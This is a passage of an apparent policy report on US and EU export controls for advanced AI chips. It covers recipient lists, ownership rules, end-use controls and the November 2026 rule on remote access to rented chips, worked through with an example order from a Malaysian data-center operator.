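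The US government keeps other lists that people easily confuse with this one. The Military End-User List names organisations, mainly in China and Russia, that BIS has found to be part of a country's armed forces or to support them. Exporters need a licence to send them certain goods. The list is not exhaustive, so exporters must still consider whether an unlisted buyer is a military end user. The list changes little for advanced AI chips going to China, because the chip controls already require a licence.

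The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021, identifies "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, and CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries. Being listed does not create an export licence requirement. It restricts the Pentagon's purchases, damages the company's reputation and gives Congress a ready-made list for other penalties. Exporters may reasonably treat a match as a red flag, but rule-writers should not assume that all US blacklists have the same effect.

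### Headquarters and owners

BIS can avoid the problem of new names by describing the companies it restricts instead of listing them. The headquarters test for advanced chips depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based, so it covers a Chinese company's new subsidiary immediately, even if BIS doesn't know the subsidiary exists.

The test covers harmless companies as well as dangerous ones. It treats a Chinese supermarket chain's office in Singapore the same as a Chinese AI developer's. Host governments may also dislike a rule that treats companies registered under their own laws as foreign. Still, the test does much less damage to bystanders than a country rule, because it does not cover locally owned buyers.

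A company can try to escape the test by moving its headquarters or dividing its ownership. If five Chinese investors each own 20 percent of a company run from Singapore, the company is entirely Chinese-owned but has no Chinese parent. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this. When data centers and chip exporters check customers under the remote-access rule, BIS now expects them to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in arms-embargoed countries.

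BIS also based a rule on ownership in September 2025, known as the 50% rule or the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company's listing on the Entity List did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations owned at least half, directly or indirectly. It did the same for the Military End-User List and for some companies under Treasury sanctions.

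Exporters had to add up the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company held 30 percent of a buyer and another held 25 percent, the rule covered the buyer because the total was 55 percent. The rule also applied through chains of ownership. If a listed company owned 60 percent of a holding company, which owned 50 percent of the buyer, the rule covered the buyer even though the listed company's economic share was only 30 percent.

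Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, is an example of why BIS wanted a 50% rule. BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries, including one in Taiwan, until March 2025. For those two years, the parent's listing did not by itself stop suppliers from selling to the six subsidiaries, although the controls on advanced chips still applied. A 50% rule would have covered any majority-owned subsidiary from the day BIS listed the parent.

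The ownership rule would not have stopped every workaround. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. A customer does not own its cloud provider, so an ownership test does not cover such rentals. Listed owners can also avoid the test by reducing their stake to 49 percent. The rule partly addressed this by treating a large minority stake as a red flag and by requiring a licence where an exporter knew of a listed owner but could not determine the size of its stake.

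Restricting buyers by who owns them puts a heavy burden on exporters, who have to trace shareholders through countries where company registers are incomplete or closed. A small distributor is much less able to do this than Nvidia. Some exporters will refuse lawful sales because they can't establish who owns the buyer.

The rule operated for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. China made a matching concession, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that it would leave its own restrictions on 16 American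 organisations suspended for another two months.

As of early December 2026, the 50% rule is suspended but has not been repealed. Exporters have to prepare for its possible return in January, which depends on trade talks. Beijing cared enough about the rule to bargain over it, probably because one short text could extend the restrictions to a great many Chinese companies at once.

### Listing the buyers one trusts

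A government can also list the buyers it trusts. Once BIS has vetted a company and made it a "validated end user", exporters can send it specified goods without a new licence for each shipment. BIS created a version of this status for data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule's universal and national approvals developed from it.

An approved list requires companies to show that they are safe, whereas an Entity List relies on officials to find the dangerous ones. Being unknown doesn't help a new front company get approved, because it has to explain who owns it and how it will guard the chips. Exporters also know clearly which companies they can sell to. The remaining danger is that an approved company changes its behaviour or loses control of its chips, so BIS has to keep checking after the approval.

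Vetting takes time and favours companies that already have lawyers and security staff. CSIS expected American cloud companies to meet many of the Diffusion Rule's requirements as a matter of routine, while operators in middle-tier countries might have to replace Chinese networking equipment. Brookings' warning about a privileged group of companies applies to any list of vetted companies, and the problem is more serious when chips are scarce for everyone else.

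BIS can also withdraw approval. In 2025 it revoked the status that had let Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without individual licences, though both had invested billions of dollars in those factories. It later gave them permission a year at a time. A company deciding whether to build a data center that will operate for fifteen years will consider the risk of losing approval.

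Lists of approved buyers suit goods with a small number of large buyers, such as advanced AI chips, because officials can examine each buyer properly. They would not work for laptops, which have too many buyers to examine. The lists work best when exports otherwise require a licence, since buyers who can get chips without approval have no reason to apply for it.

### The Malaysian order

Under the Diffusion Rule, the Malaysian operator's 10,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of 158.32 million, would have used about a fifth of Malaysia's national cap. BIS would have presumed approval as long as there was room under the cap. Four such orders would have fitted, and a fifth order would have exceeded the cap by 1.6 million TPP, or about 100 chips. Operators would have had a strong reason to order early, or to apply for national validated end-user status and avoid the cap.

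Under the rules in force in December 2026, small changes to the buyer produce different results:

| Buyer of the 10,000 chips | Licence required because of the recipient? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian operator | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a French company | Yes, because of the destination |
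| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, because of the destination and the parent |
| Malaysian company on the Entity List | Yes, and BIS would usually refuse |
| Polish company in Poland with no foreign parent | No |

The Singapore subsidiary that rents 1,000 of the chips would need a licence to buy them, both because it is in Singapore and because its parent is Chinese. As a renter it receives no chips, so the headquarters test does not cover it. The rental falls under the separate rule on remote access.

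If the Chinese parent were on the Entity List, its listing would not currently cover the Singapore subsidiary. If the 50% rule came back into force in January, the listing would cover the subsidiary, but only for goods sent to it. The rule would matter more if listed Chinese companies together owned half of the Malaysian operator, because the operator would then face the same restrictions as its owners, and BIS would probably refuse it all 10,000 chips.

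## Restricting by end use

A recipient-based control applies the same rule to everything a buyer orders. If a university in Shanghai wants one batch of chips to study proteins and another to simulate missile flight, the control has to restrict both or neither. An end-use control can require a licence for the missile work alone, but the exporter then has to find out which batch is for which purpose, usually before shipping the chips and often with little evidence beyond the university's own statement.

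### The parts of an end-use control

The US versions are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS enforces. Each describes a forbidden use and the goods and countries it covers. Some, known as "catch-all" controls, cover every item under US jurisdiction, including goods too ordinary for the Commerce Control List. Under such a rule, a common industrial pump needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a nerve gas plant.

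Most of these rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them. According to an article on NYU's compliance blog, this standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and targets wilful blindness. The question in practice is "What did you really think was happening?" The definition gives no percentage, so a seller who sees a one-in-three chance that a customer works for the army can't tell from the text whether to apply for a licence.

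Red flags make the standard easier for a sales department to use. In January 2026, the guidance in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Steps for Using the EAR* listed 29 of them. One is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and another is a customer who turns down routine installation. An exporter who notices a red flag has to look into it. If there is an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.

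An exporter who notices nothing odd can generally rely on what the customer says, which gives companies a reason not to ask many questions. To counter this, the guidance bars companies from telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use, and it allows one employee's knowledge to count as the company's. Still, these provisions mostly penalize companies for avoiding information, and an exporter is not to blame if a customer lies convincingly.

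The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also inform a company that a particular export needs a licence. It can do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. According to BIS's overview of part 744, goods already on their way have to stop until the exporter gets a licence. A company that has heard nothing from BIS still has to judge for itself whether its sales need a licence.

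BIS has used this power to restrict sales of certain chips to entire countries, as well as single suspicious sales. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that the government had told it to get licences for A100 and H100 chips going to China and Russia, because of the risk of military use. In April 2025 the government sent a similar notice for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, citing the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use it. Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. These were legally end-use measures, but they worked like country-wide controls because they applied regardless of what a particular customer was doing. They were also quick, because BIS did not have to publish a rule first. But such a notice binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling similar chips until it gets one too.

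### Military and intelligence uses

Section 744.21 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers seven countries. It applies to every item under US jurisdiction for Russia and Belarus, and to a specified list of goods for China, Myanmar, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

"Military end use" means building an item into a weapon or other military equipment, or using it to help operate, maintain, develop or produce such equipment. "Military end users" include the armed services, the national police, most government intelligence bodies, and any company whose work is intended to support military end uses. A private company in Shenzhen that writes targeting software for army drones is therefore a military end user, even if none of its owners or staff are soldiers.

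These definitions work well for a chip that goes into a radar but less well for one that trains a general-purpose AI model. If the drone company trains the model, the rule covers the chip. If a civilian company trains it to answer customers' questions and the army later downloads a copy, the army benefits just as much, but the company probably had no military end use when it bought the chip.

Advanced AI chips need a licence for China whatever their use, but the use affects how officials review the application. Under section 744.21, officials presume denial for any item that needs a licence for any reason and is intended for a Chinese military end use. That made little difference while BIS presumed denial for civilian buyers too. End use has mattered more since January 2026, when BIS moved H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review and required exporters to certify that no end-use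 control prohibits the sale.

A stricter rule applies to military intelligence. In 2018 Congress directed the president to control Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented this in January 2021 through section 744.22 of the EAR, its rule on military-intelligence end uses and end users. The section covers every item under US jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. It names some of the organisations concerned, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

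A government can keep end-use rules after it relaxes others. When BIS removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5 in February 2026, it kept the country under the military and military-intelligence rules, according to the Federal Register. BIS could then treat Cambodia as an ordinary destination for more kinds of trade and still refuse exports to its army.

### Supercomputers and chip factories

Section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule titled *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, applies even without a military connection. BIS introduced it in the October 2022 rule, and it originally covered China and Macau. In 2023 BIS extended the supercomputer and chip factory provisions to all of Country Group D:5.

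The EAR defines a supercomputer by size. It is a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about the volume of three or four family houses. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H200 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 1,500 of them are enough:

100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,493

The control covers ordinary processors, computers and components that exporters could otherwise often send to China without a licence. Exporters need one if they know that somebody will use the items to build, run or repair a supercomputer there. Even a supercomputer for weather forecasting counts, because BIS chose a measurable use, the operation of a very large computer, as a proxy for the uses it fears, such as nuclear weapons design.

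The provision on chip factories is broader still, covering any item under US jurisdiction that the exporter knows will be used to develop or make chips at an "advanced-node" plant in a D:5 country. For processors, that means a plant producing chips of roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. The restriction applies to the whole plant, so a part for an older production line in the same building also needs a licence.

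BIS also restricts exporters who don't know what a Chinese chip factory makes. They need a licence to sell it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology unless they can establish that it makes no advanced chips. Under most end-use controls, by contrast, not knowing the end use protects the exporter. Another provision covers software for designing advanced chips that a Chinese factory will produce.

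Some of the red flags show how closely BIS has had to define a factory. If an older plant has a bridge or tunnel to one that makes advanced chips, the exporter must treat the two as one facility unless BIS has issued an opinion that clears the neighbour. It is also a red flag if an older plant orders equipment more advanced than it needs, or if a distributor orders a machine that the manufacturer normally installs for a particular factory.

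End-use controls are better suited to factories than to data centers. A plant that wants to move from older chips to advanced ones has to buy particular machines, install them over months and keep calling in the manufacturers' engineers, and any of these manufacturers may notice the change. But a data center can switch from harmless to harmful work without buying anything.

BIS relies partly on ownership even when it restricts by end use. It presumes denial of license applications for Chinese-owned factories, but approval for factories in China owned by companies from the US or certain allied countries. It reviews applications case by case when a foreign product that US rules don't cover could do the same job.

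### The European Union's catch-all clauses

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has a common list of controlled goods and several clauses for goods that are not on it. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities say they are or may be intended for one of three purposes:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
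- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military equipment that somebody exported from the EU illegally

An exporter who knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. So a German company that learns a customer will use its gaming graphics cards to simulate nuclear warheads must report this and wait, while an American company in the same position must apply for a licence itself or abandon the sale. Under the European procedure, governments can learn of doubtful deals they might otherwise miss. But "aware" is a narrower standard than awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who merely has grounds for suspicion must report them only if the member state requires it.

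EU member states can disagree about whether the military clause covers China, the country that matters most to AI chip controls. The regulation refers to arms embargoes imposed by formal decisions of the EU Council, the UN Security Council or the OSCE, a European security organisation, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration by European leaders in 1989.

Together, Articles 9 and 10 can extend one member state's export controls to others. Article 9 allows a member state to control unlisted goods, whatever their use, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to require licences for some of ASML's advanced chipmaking machines. Article 10 adds an end-use condition. Once the European Commission has published a national list of goods controlled under Article 9, authorities elsewhere in the EU must require a licence for those goods if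 they have told the exporter that the goods may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights.

A French authority can thus act on a Dutch list, but only after identifying a worrying use and contacting the exporter. The EU therefore depends on officials in 27 countries to notice worrying transactions. But human rights are a separate ground for control, which suits a government trying to keep its technology out of police surveillance.

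### The case for targeting the use

End-use controls are attractive mainly because they can leave civilian trade alone. The exporter keeps that revenue, and Chinese chip designers do not gain customers who would switch only because of a ban. A member of Congress raised this concern about the 2022 controls, passing on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in its reply, published in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that controls that only the United States applies can put American companies at a disadvantage.

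An end-use control also states the harm it is meant to prevent. Officials who refuse a sale because the chips would help design a missile can explain their decision without claiming that a whole country's economy is dangerous. Other governments find such controls easier to join. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every country to have end-user controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, agreed in 2003 to control unlisted goods for military use in embargoed countries. An ally may therefore need no new law to refuse chips to a weapons laboratory, but it would have to make a political decision about China to refuse them to Chinese online shops.

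End-use restrictions are also hard to design around. Nvidia could design the H800 and H20 to fall just below technical thresholds, but it could not have designed a chip to avoid a rule against nuclear weapons work, because that rule applies whatever the chip's specifications.

### What the exporter cannot see

All of these advantages depend on the exporter knowing the use, and computing power is unusually easy to move from one use to another. Suppose a Chinese video company has 10,000 H200s for recommending clips. Each can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the company gets 40 percent of that in practice, the cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 language model from which ChatGPT later developed, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. The cluster could repeat that in 22 hours:

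3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 79,000 seconds

The company could switch its chips from recommending clips to training a model, and have the trained model a day later. Only data would enter or leave the building. The exporter, who carefully checked the customer before selling the chips a year earlier, would not know. Most of these rules depend on what the exporter knew at the time of the sale, so honest answers then are enough even if the customer's plans change later.

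The army can also use the results of civilian work, even if the chips stay with their civilian owner and are used only for civilian purposes. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior US official who said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models, so an army unit could use them without asking the company.

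### Does civilian computing reach the Chinese army?

Under President Xi Jinping, China made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015 and set up a central commission for it in 2017. The policy encourages the armed forces to buy from private companies and to share research with them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. With the policy and law as written, a certificate of civilian use may give little assurance that an export will stay out of military hands.

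*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a Georgetown University study, used public purchasing records to examine 343 contracts from 2020 for AI equipment bought by Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies. It identified 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded since 2010, and only 22 were on US export control or sanctions lists.

*Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a later study from the same university, searched the military purchasing records for AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 it could identify, and it found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined a much larger sample of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 338 organisations that won at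 least two contracts were neither traditional defence companies nor research institutes.

Journalists have found purchases by organisations that should have had no access. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, on the Entity List since 1997, had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. A year later, Reuters found tenders showing that Chinese military bodies, universities and state institutes had obtained Nvidia's restricted chips, usually in very small numbers. Harbin Institute of Technology, also on the Entity List, bought six A100s.

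This is strong evidence that the Chinese army buys AI from private companies, many of which are not on any list. It is much weaker evidence that civilian companies hand over chips they bought for other work. The studies start from the army's suppliers, so they cannot show what share of Chinese AI companies supply the army. If 300 out of 4,000 do, a country-wide rule would restrict 3,700 companies that don't. The records also leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most important ones.

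Critics think American officials exaggerate the link between Chinese companies and the military. Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argued that the strategy is largely an aspiration, and that Beijing pursues it because the barriers between its civilian and defence sectors are still high. If Beijing could order every company to help, it would have less need for a strategy to encourage them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, and the purchasing records show that military buyers did want the chips, at least before 2024.

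The critics can also point out that an army does not need military-civil fusion to benefit from civilian AI. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. If such researchers can use American models, keeping chips from Chinese civilian companies denies the military less than it seems to. This weakens the case for country-wide controls based on military use alone, but not the case for controls that aim to slow China's whole AI industry.

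### The two methods compared

| | Recipient-based control | End-use control |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Restricts a covered buyer's harmless work and misses harmful work by others | Can separate one buyer's harmful and harmless work, if the exporter knows which is which |
| Verifiability | Exporter checks addresses, lists and owners before shipment | Somebody has to know what happens after delivery |
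| Burden of proof | Exporter needs a licence once the buyer falls in the class | BIS usually has to show what the exporter knew |
| Evasion | Front companies, resellers, divided ownership | False statements and later changes of use |
| Collateral cost | Lost sales to harmless buyers | Compliance work, and harmless buyers refused out of caution |

Suppose exporters receive 1,000 orders from China, 40 of them for military work. An end-use control might lead them to stop half of the military orders (20) and, by mistake, 5 percent of the civilian orders (48). If nobody smuggled anything, a country-wide ban would block all 40 military orders and all 960 civilian ones.

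For machine parts, the end-use control may well be the better choice. Each missed order helps only one workshop, so stopping half of the harmful orders prevents about half the harm. But AI models are easy to copy. If one missed order lets a military laboratory train a good model, that laboratory can give copies to every other unit, and the 20 successful refusals achieve much less. A government can therefore tolerate fewer mistakes when buyers can easily share what they make.

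Under a broad recipient rule, BIS does not have to prove what the exporter knew. If a company ships an H200 to Shanghai without a licence, the destination provides most of the evidence BIS needs. Under a military end-use rule, BIS also needs emails, red flags or witnesses to show that the company knew about the military use. End-use controls therefore depend heavily on exporters' honesty and on government intelligence, though the intelligence can be very good for a few known weapons programmes.

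In October 2022 the United States decided that its end-use rules against military work and the hundreds of names on its Entity List were not enough to control advanced chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives part of the reasoning in a passage about Americans who help Chinese chipmakers. Existing rules depended on what those people knew, and military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. BIS therefore required licences for such help even when the person giving it could not determine the precise end use.

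For chips, the same rule required a licence regardless of use, and BIS reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial because of the risk of weapons work or human rights abuses. BIS still used end-use controls for supercomputers and factories, because it could hardly ban every ordinary processor and machine part they might need.

The change also suited the broader aim of slowing all of China's frontier AI, most of which is ordinary commercial work by civilian companies. A control on military end uses would not restrict that work even if exporters applied it perfectly.

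### Uses defined by whom they serve

Several rules now combine restrictions by end use and by recipient, defining a use partly by who benefits from it. Under the military-intelligence rule, for example, developing or repairing a weapon counts as a "military-intelligence end use" only if the work is intended to support a military intelligence organisation. The same repair for an infantry unit falls under the ordinary military rule.

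The November 2026 rule on remote access applies this idea to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control "a logical extension" of its existing restrictions on selling chips to those companies.

This design removes some of the guesswork, because a data center operator knows who pays the bill, though it may not know what the customer is computing. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if a data center begins such work after the chips have arrived, even if its current operator had no part in the original export. A military end-use rule based only on what the exporter knew on the day of shipment would not cover this. But the hybrid also has the weaknesses of a recipient-based control. Customers can conceal their owners, and a Chinese drug company counts against the limit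 just as a Chinese AI laboratory does.

The Malaysian transaction would pass most of the older end-use rules. The operator's 10,000 H200s have nearly seven times the 64-bit capacity needed to qualify as a supercomputer, but section 744.23 covers only supercomputers in Macau and D:5 countries, which do not include Malaysia. Nothing suggests that the chips would be used for military work. If the exporter learned that the Singapore subsidiary's Chinese parent designed army drones, that would be a red flag, and a licence application for chips to do that work would face a presumption of denial. Otherwise, the older rules would treat the rented 1,000 chips like the other 9,000. The November rule treats them differently because the subsidiary has a Chinese parent, whatever it uses them for.

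## Controlling remote access to chips abroad

A Chinese company can train an AI model on chips it doesn't own. It can rent machines in a Malaysian data center, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. From 2009 until November 2026, US export controls did not restrict most such rentals.

### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules covered cloud and grid computing, in which customers run programs on somebody else's machines over a network. BIS (2009) answered that providing computing capacity was not subject to the rules, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider is also not the exporter of any results that a customer abroad takes home. BIS added that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

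Under the opinion, a provider still exported controlled software or unpublished technical manuals if it sent them to customers. Americans also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles in certain countries. But the company had told BIS that a provider could not see what its customers were running, so few providers would ever have known that their service was being used this way.

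BIS even loosened an existing restriction. Exporters could send some computers abroad without a licence as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. A provider that pooled its machines therefore had fewer duties than one that rented them out individually.

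The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the users of cloud services rather than the providers. BIS issued another opinion in 2011, on cloud companies' foreign IT staff. A third, the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned online shops whose customers use software without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software, since the customer only sends data to a server and gets processed data back. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought this opinion completed the guidance on how cloud companies could serve foreigners without export licences.

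These opinions did little harm while customers mostly rented computers to store files and run websites. After October 2022, an exporter needed a licence to send a single H100 to a company in Shanghai, but under the opinions a data center in Johor could rent ten thousand of them to the same company.

BIS began to close the gap in May 2025, when it updated its earlier opinions in a policy statement and warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and weapons work in China (BIS, 2025). An exporter might need a licence to supply a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train models for such purposes. Ordinary commercial rentals remained unrestricted.

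### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule, which added section 744.24 to the EAR, covers commercial rentals too. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule does not entirely overturn the 2009 position. BIS still doesn't call renting an export, but it requires a licence to send chips to a data center that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

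The section covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. An exporter needs a licence if, when it ships, it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to the restricted customers. "Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR.

Because the test applies to the data center, the licence requirement appears to cover even chips that no Chinese customer will use. If an operator rents 1,000 of its chips to a Chinese company and orders 2,000 more for a Malaysian bank, the new order goes into a data center that already exceeds the limit. The operator risks its chip supply for every customer in that data center, so it has a strong reason to find out who its customers are.

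The threshold for a large amount is more than 12 million TPP in total. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because the section adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest.

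How to count several customers is less clear. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H200s from the same data center, only their combined total exceeds the threshold, and a cautious operator will use that total.

The section applies to customers headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, the same test that the controls on shipping chips use. It therefore covers the London office of a Beijing company but not the Beijing office of a German company, although an exporter would need a licence to ship the same chips to the Beijing office. The section also covers indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to an Indonesian reseller that it knows will pass the capacity on to a Chinese company.

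**Changes of use after delivery.** Under the EAR, changing an item's end use within a foreign country counts as a transfer, which can need its own licence. Section 744.24 applies this to data centers. Suppose an operator buys chips in good faith to serve Malaysian customers, loses those customers a year later and finds a Chinese customer to replace them. The operator must get a licence before it exceeds the threshold. The original exporter has done nothing wrong, so the duty to apply falls on whoever holds the chips.

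Under the ordinary "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product is usually exempt from US controls if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. Section 744.24 removes this exemption. If a Korean manufacturer puts $2 million of covered American chips into a $10 million system, it cannot claim the exemption, even though the chips are only 20 percent of the system's value, when it knows that the system is going to a data center above the threshold.

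**Recommender systems.** Computing for commercial recommender systems needs no licence under this section.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so officials can approve a rental to a Chinese drug company and refuse one to a Chinese AI laboratory. But an operator cannot predict either decision with much confidence before it signs a contract.

**Existing services.** Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. The government's rules also allow it 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that takes three weeks to gather its documents could miss the deadline even if officials decide on time. An operator that continues to serve these customers without a licence may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not announce an automatic fine, perhaps because it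 can withhold new chips much more easily than it can switch off old ones.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before the 90 days run out. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

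An operator can provide 757 chips with a TPP of 15,832 each and stay below the threshold, with a total of 11,984,824. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, which is over the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so roughly 200 are enough, and three full racks of 72 exceed the threshold.

A training run depends on the total number of operations, so TPP has to be converted. Dividing 12 million trillion by a bit length of 8 gives 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of the theoretical maximum is a good result. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, chips at the threshold would therefore perform:

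1.5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is more than a hundred times as much, and the rented chips would need 26 years to do it. The leading models of late 2026 probably took even more. A Chinese company therefore cannot train a frontier model from scratch on one rental below the threshold.

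It can train a good one. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek used the H800, which has the same computing power as the H200. At the same speed, 757 chips would need about five months:

2,790,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,690 hours, or 154 days

DeepSeek's figures also imply that it got only about 17 percent of the chips' maximum 8-bit speed, so the 40 percent assumed above is high. But training methods have improved since 2024, so the same number of operations would now produce a better model.

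Running a finished model takes less computing power than training one. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 it served all its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s. The threshold allows two fifths of that at a single data center, which is far more than an intelligence agency is likely to need. BIS's threshold makes sense for slowing the training of frontier models, but it does little to prevent military use of finished ones. Preventing that depends on the older rules on military and intelligence end uses.

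TPP also measures speed, not how long the rental lasts. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H200s perform 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, whereas 700 perform 17.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. The longer rental provides almost three times as much computing but stays below the threshold.

### The Malaysian rental

The Singapore subsidiary's 1,000 chips come to 15,832,000 TPP. The Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence for the rental unless the subsidiary uses them only for recommendations. If the exporter knows about the rental before it ships, the requirement appears to cover all 10,000 chips, in addition to the licence that it needs because they are going to Malaysia. Small changes to the arrangement alter the result:

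| Arrangement | TPP for Chinese-headquartered customers, per data center or linked group | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips rented to the subsidiary | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| 700 chips rented to the subsidiary | 11,082,400 | No |
| 500 chips at each of two linked data centers | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| 700 chips from each of two unconnected operators | 11,082,400 | No |
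| 1,000 chips used only to recommend videos | 15,832,000 | No |
| 1,000 chips rented to a Malaysian bank | 0 | No |

If the operator starts with 700 chips and the subsidiary asks for another 100 next year, the total rises to 12,665,600 and the operator has to apply then.

### Objections and replies

The easiest way around the rule is to rent from several providers. A Chinese company that rents 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators has 7,000 chips totalling 110.8 million TPP, more than nine times the threshold, and none of the ten operators needs a licence under section 744.24. Each operator sees only its own contract, so only the customer knows the total.

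Defenders of the rule can answer that scattered chips are much less useful for training. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and links between distant data centers are far slower than the cables inside one. If the operators build faster connections between their sites, the sites may become "linked" and count together. But engineers have found ways to train with less communication. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, thousands of times fewer than Grok 4's training, so it does not show that the method works at the frontier.

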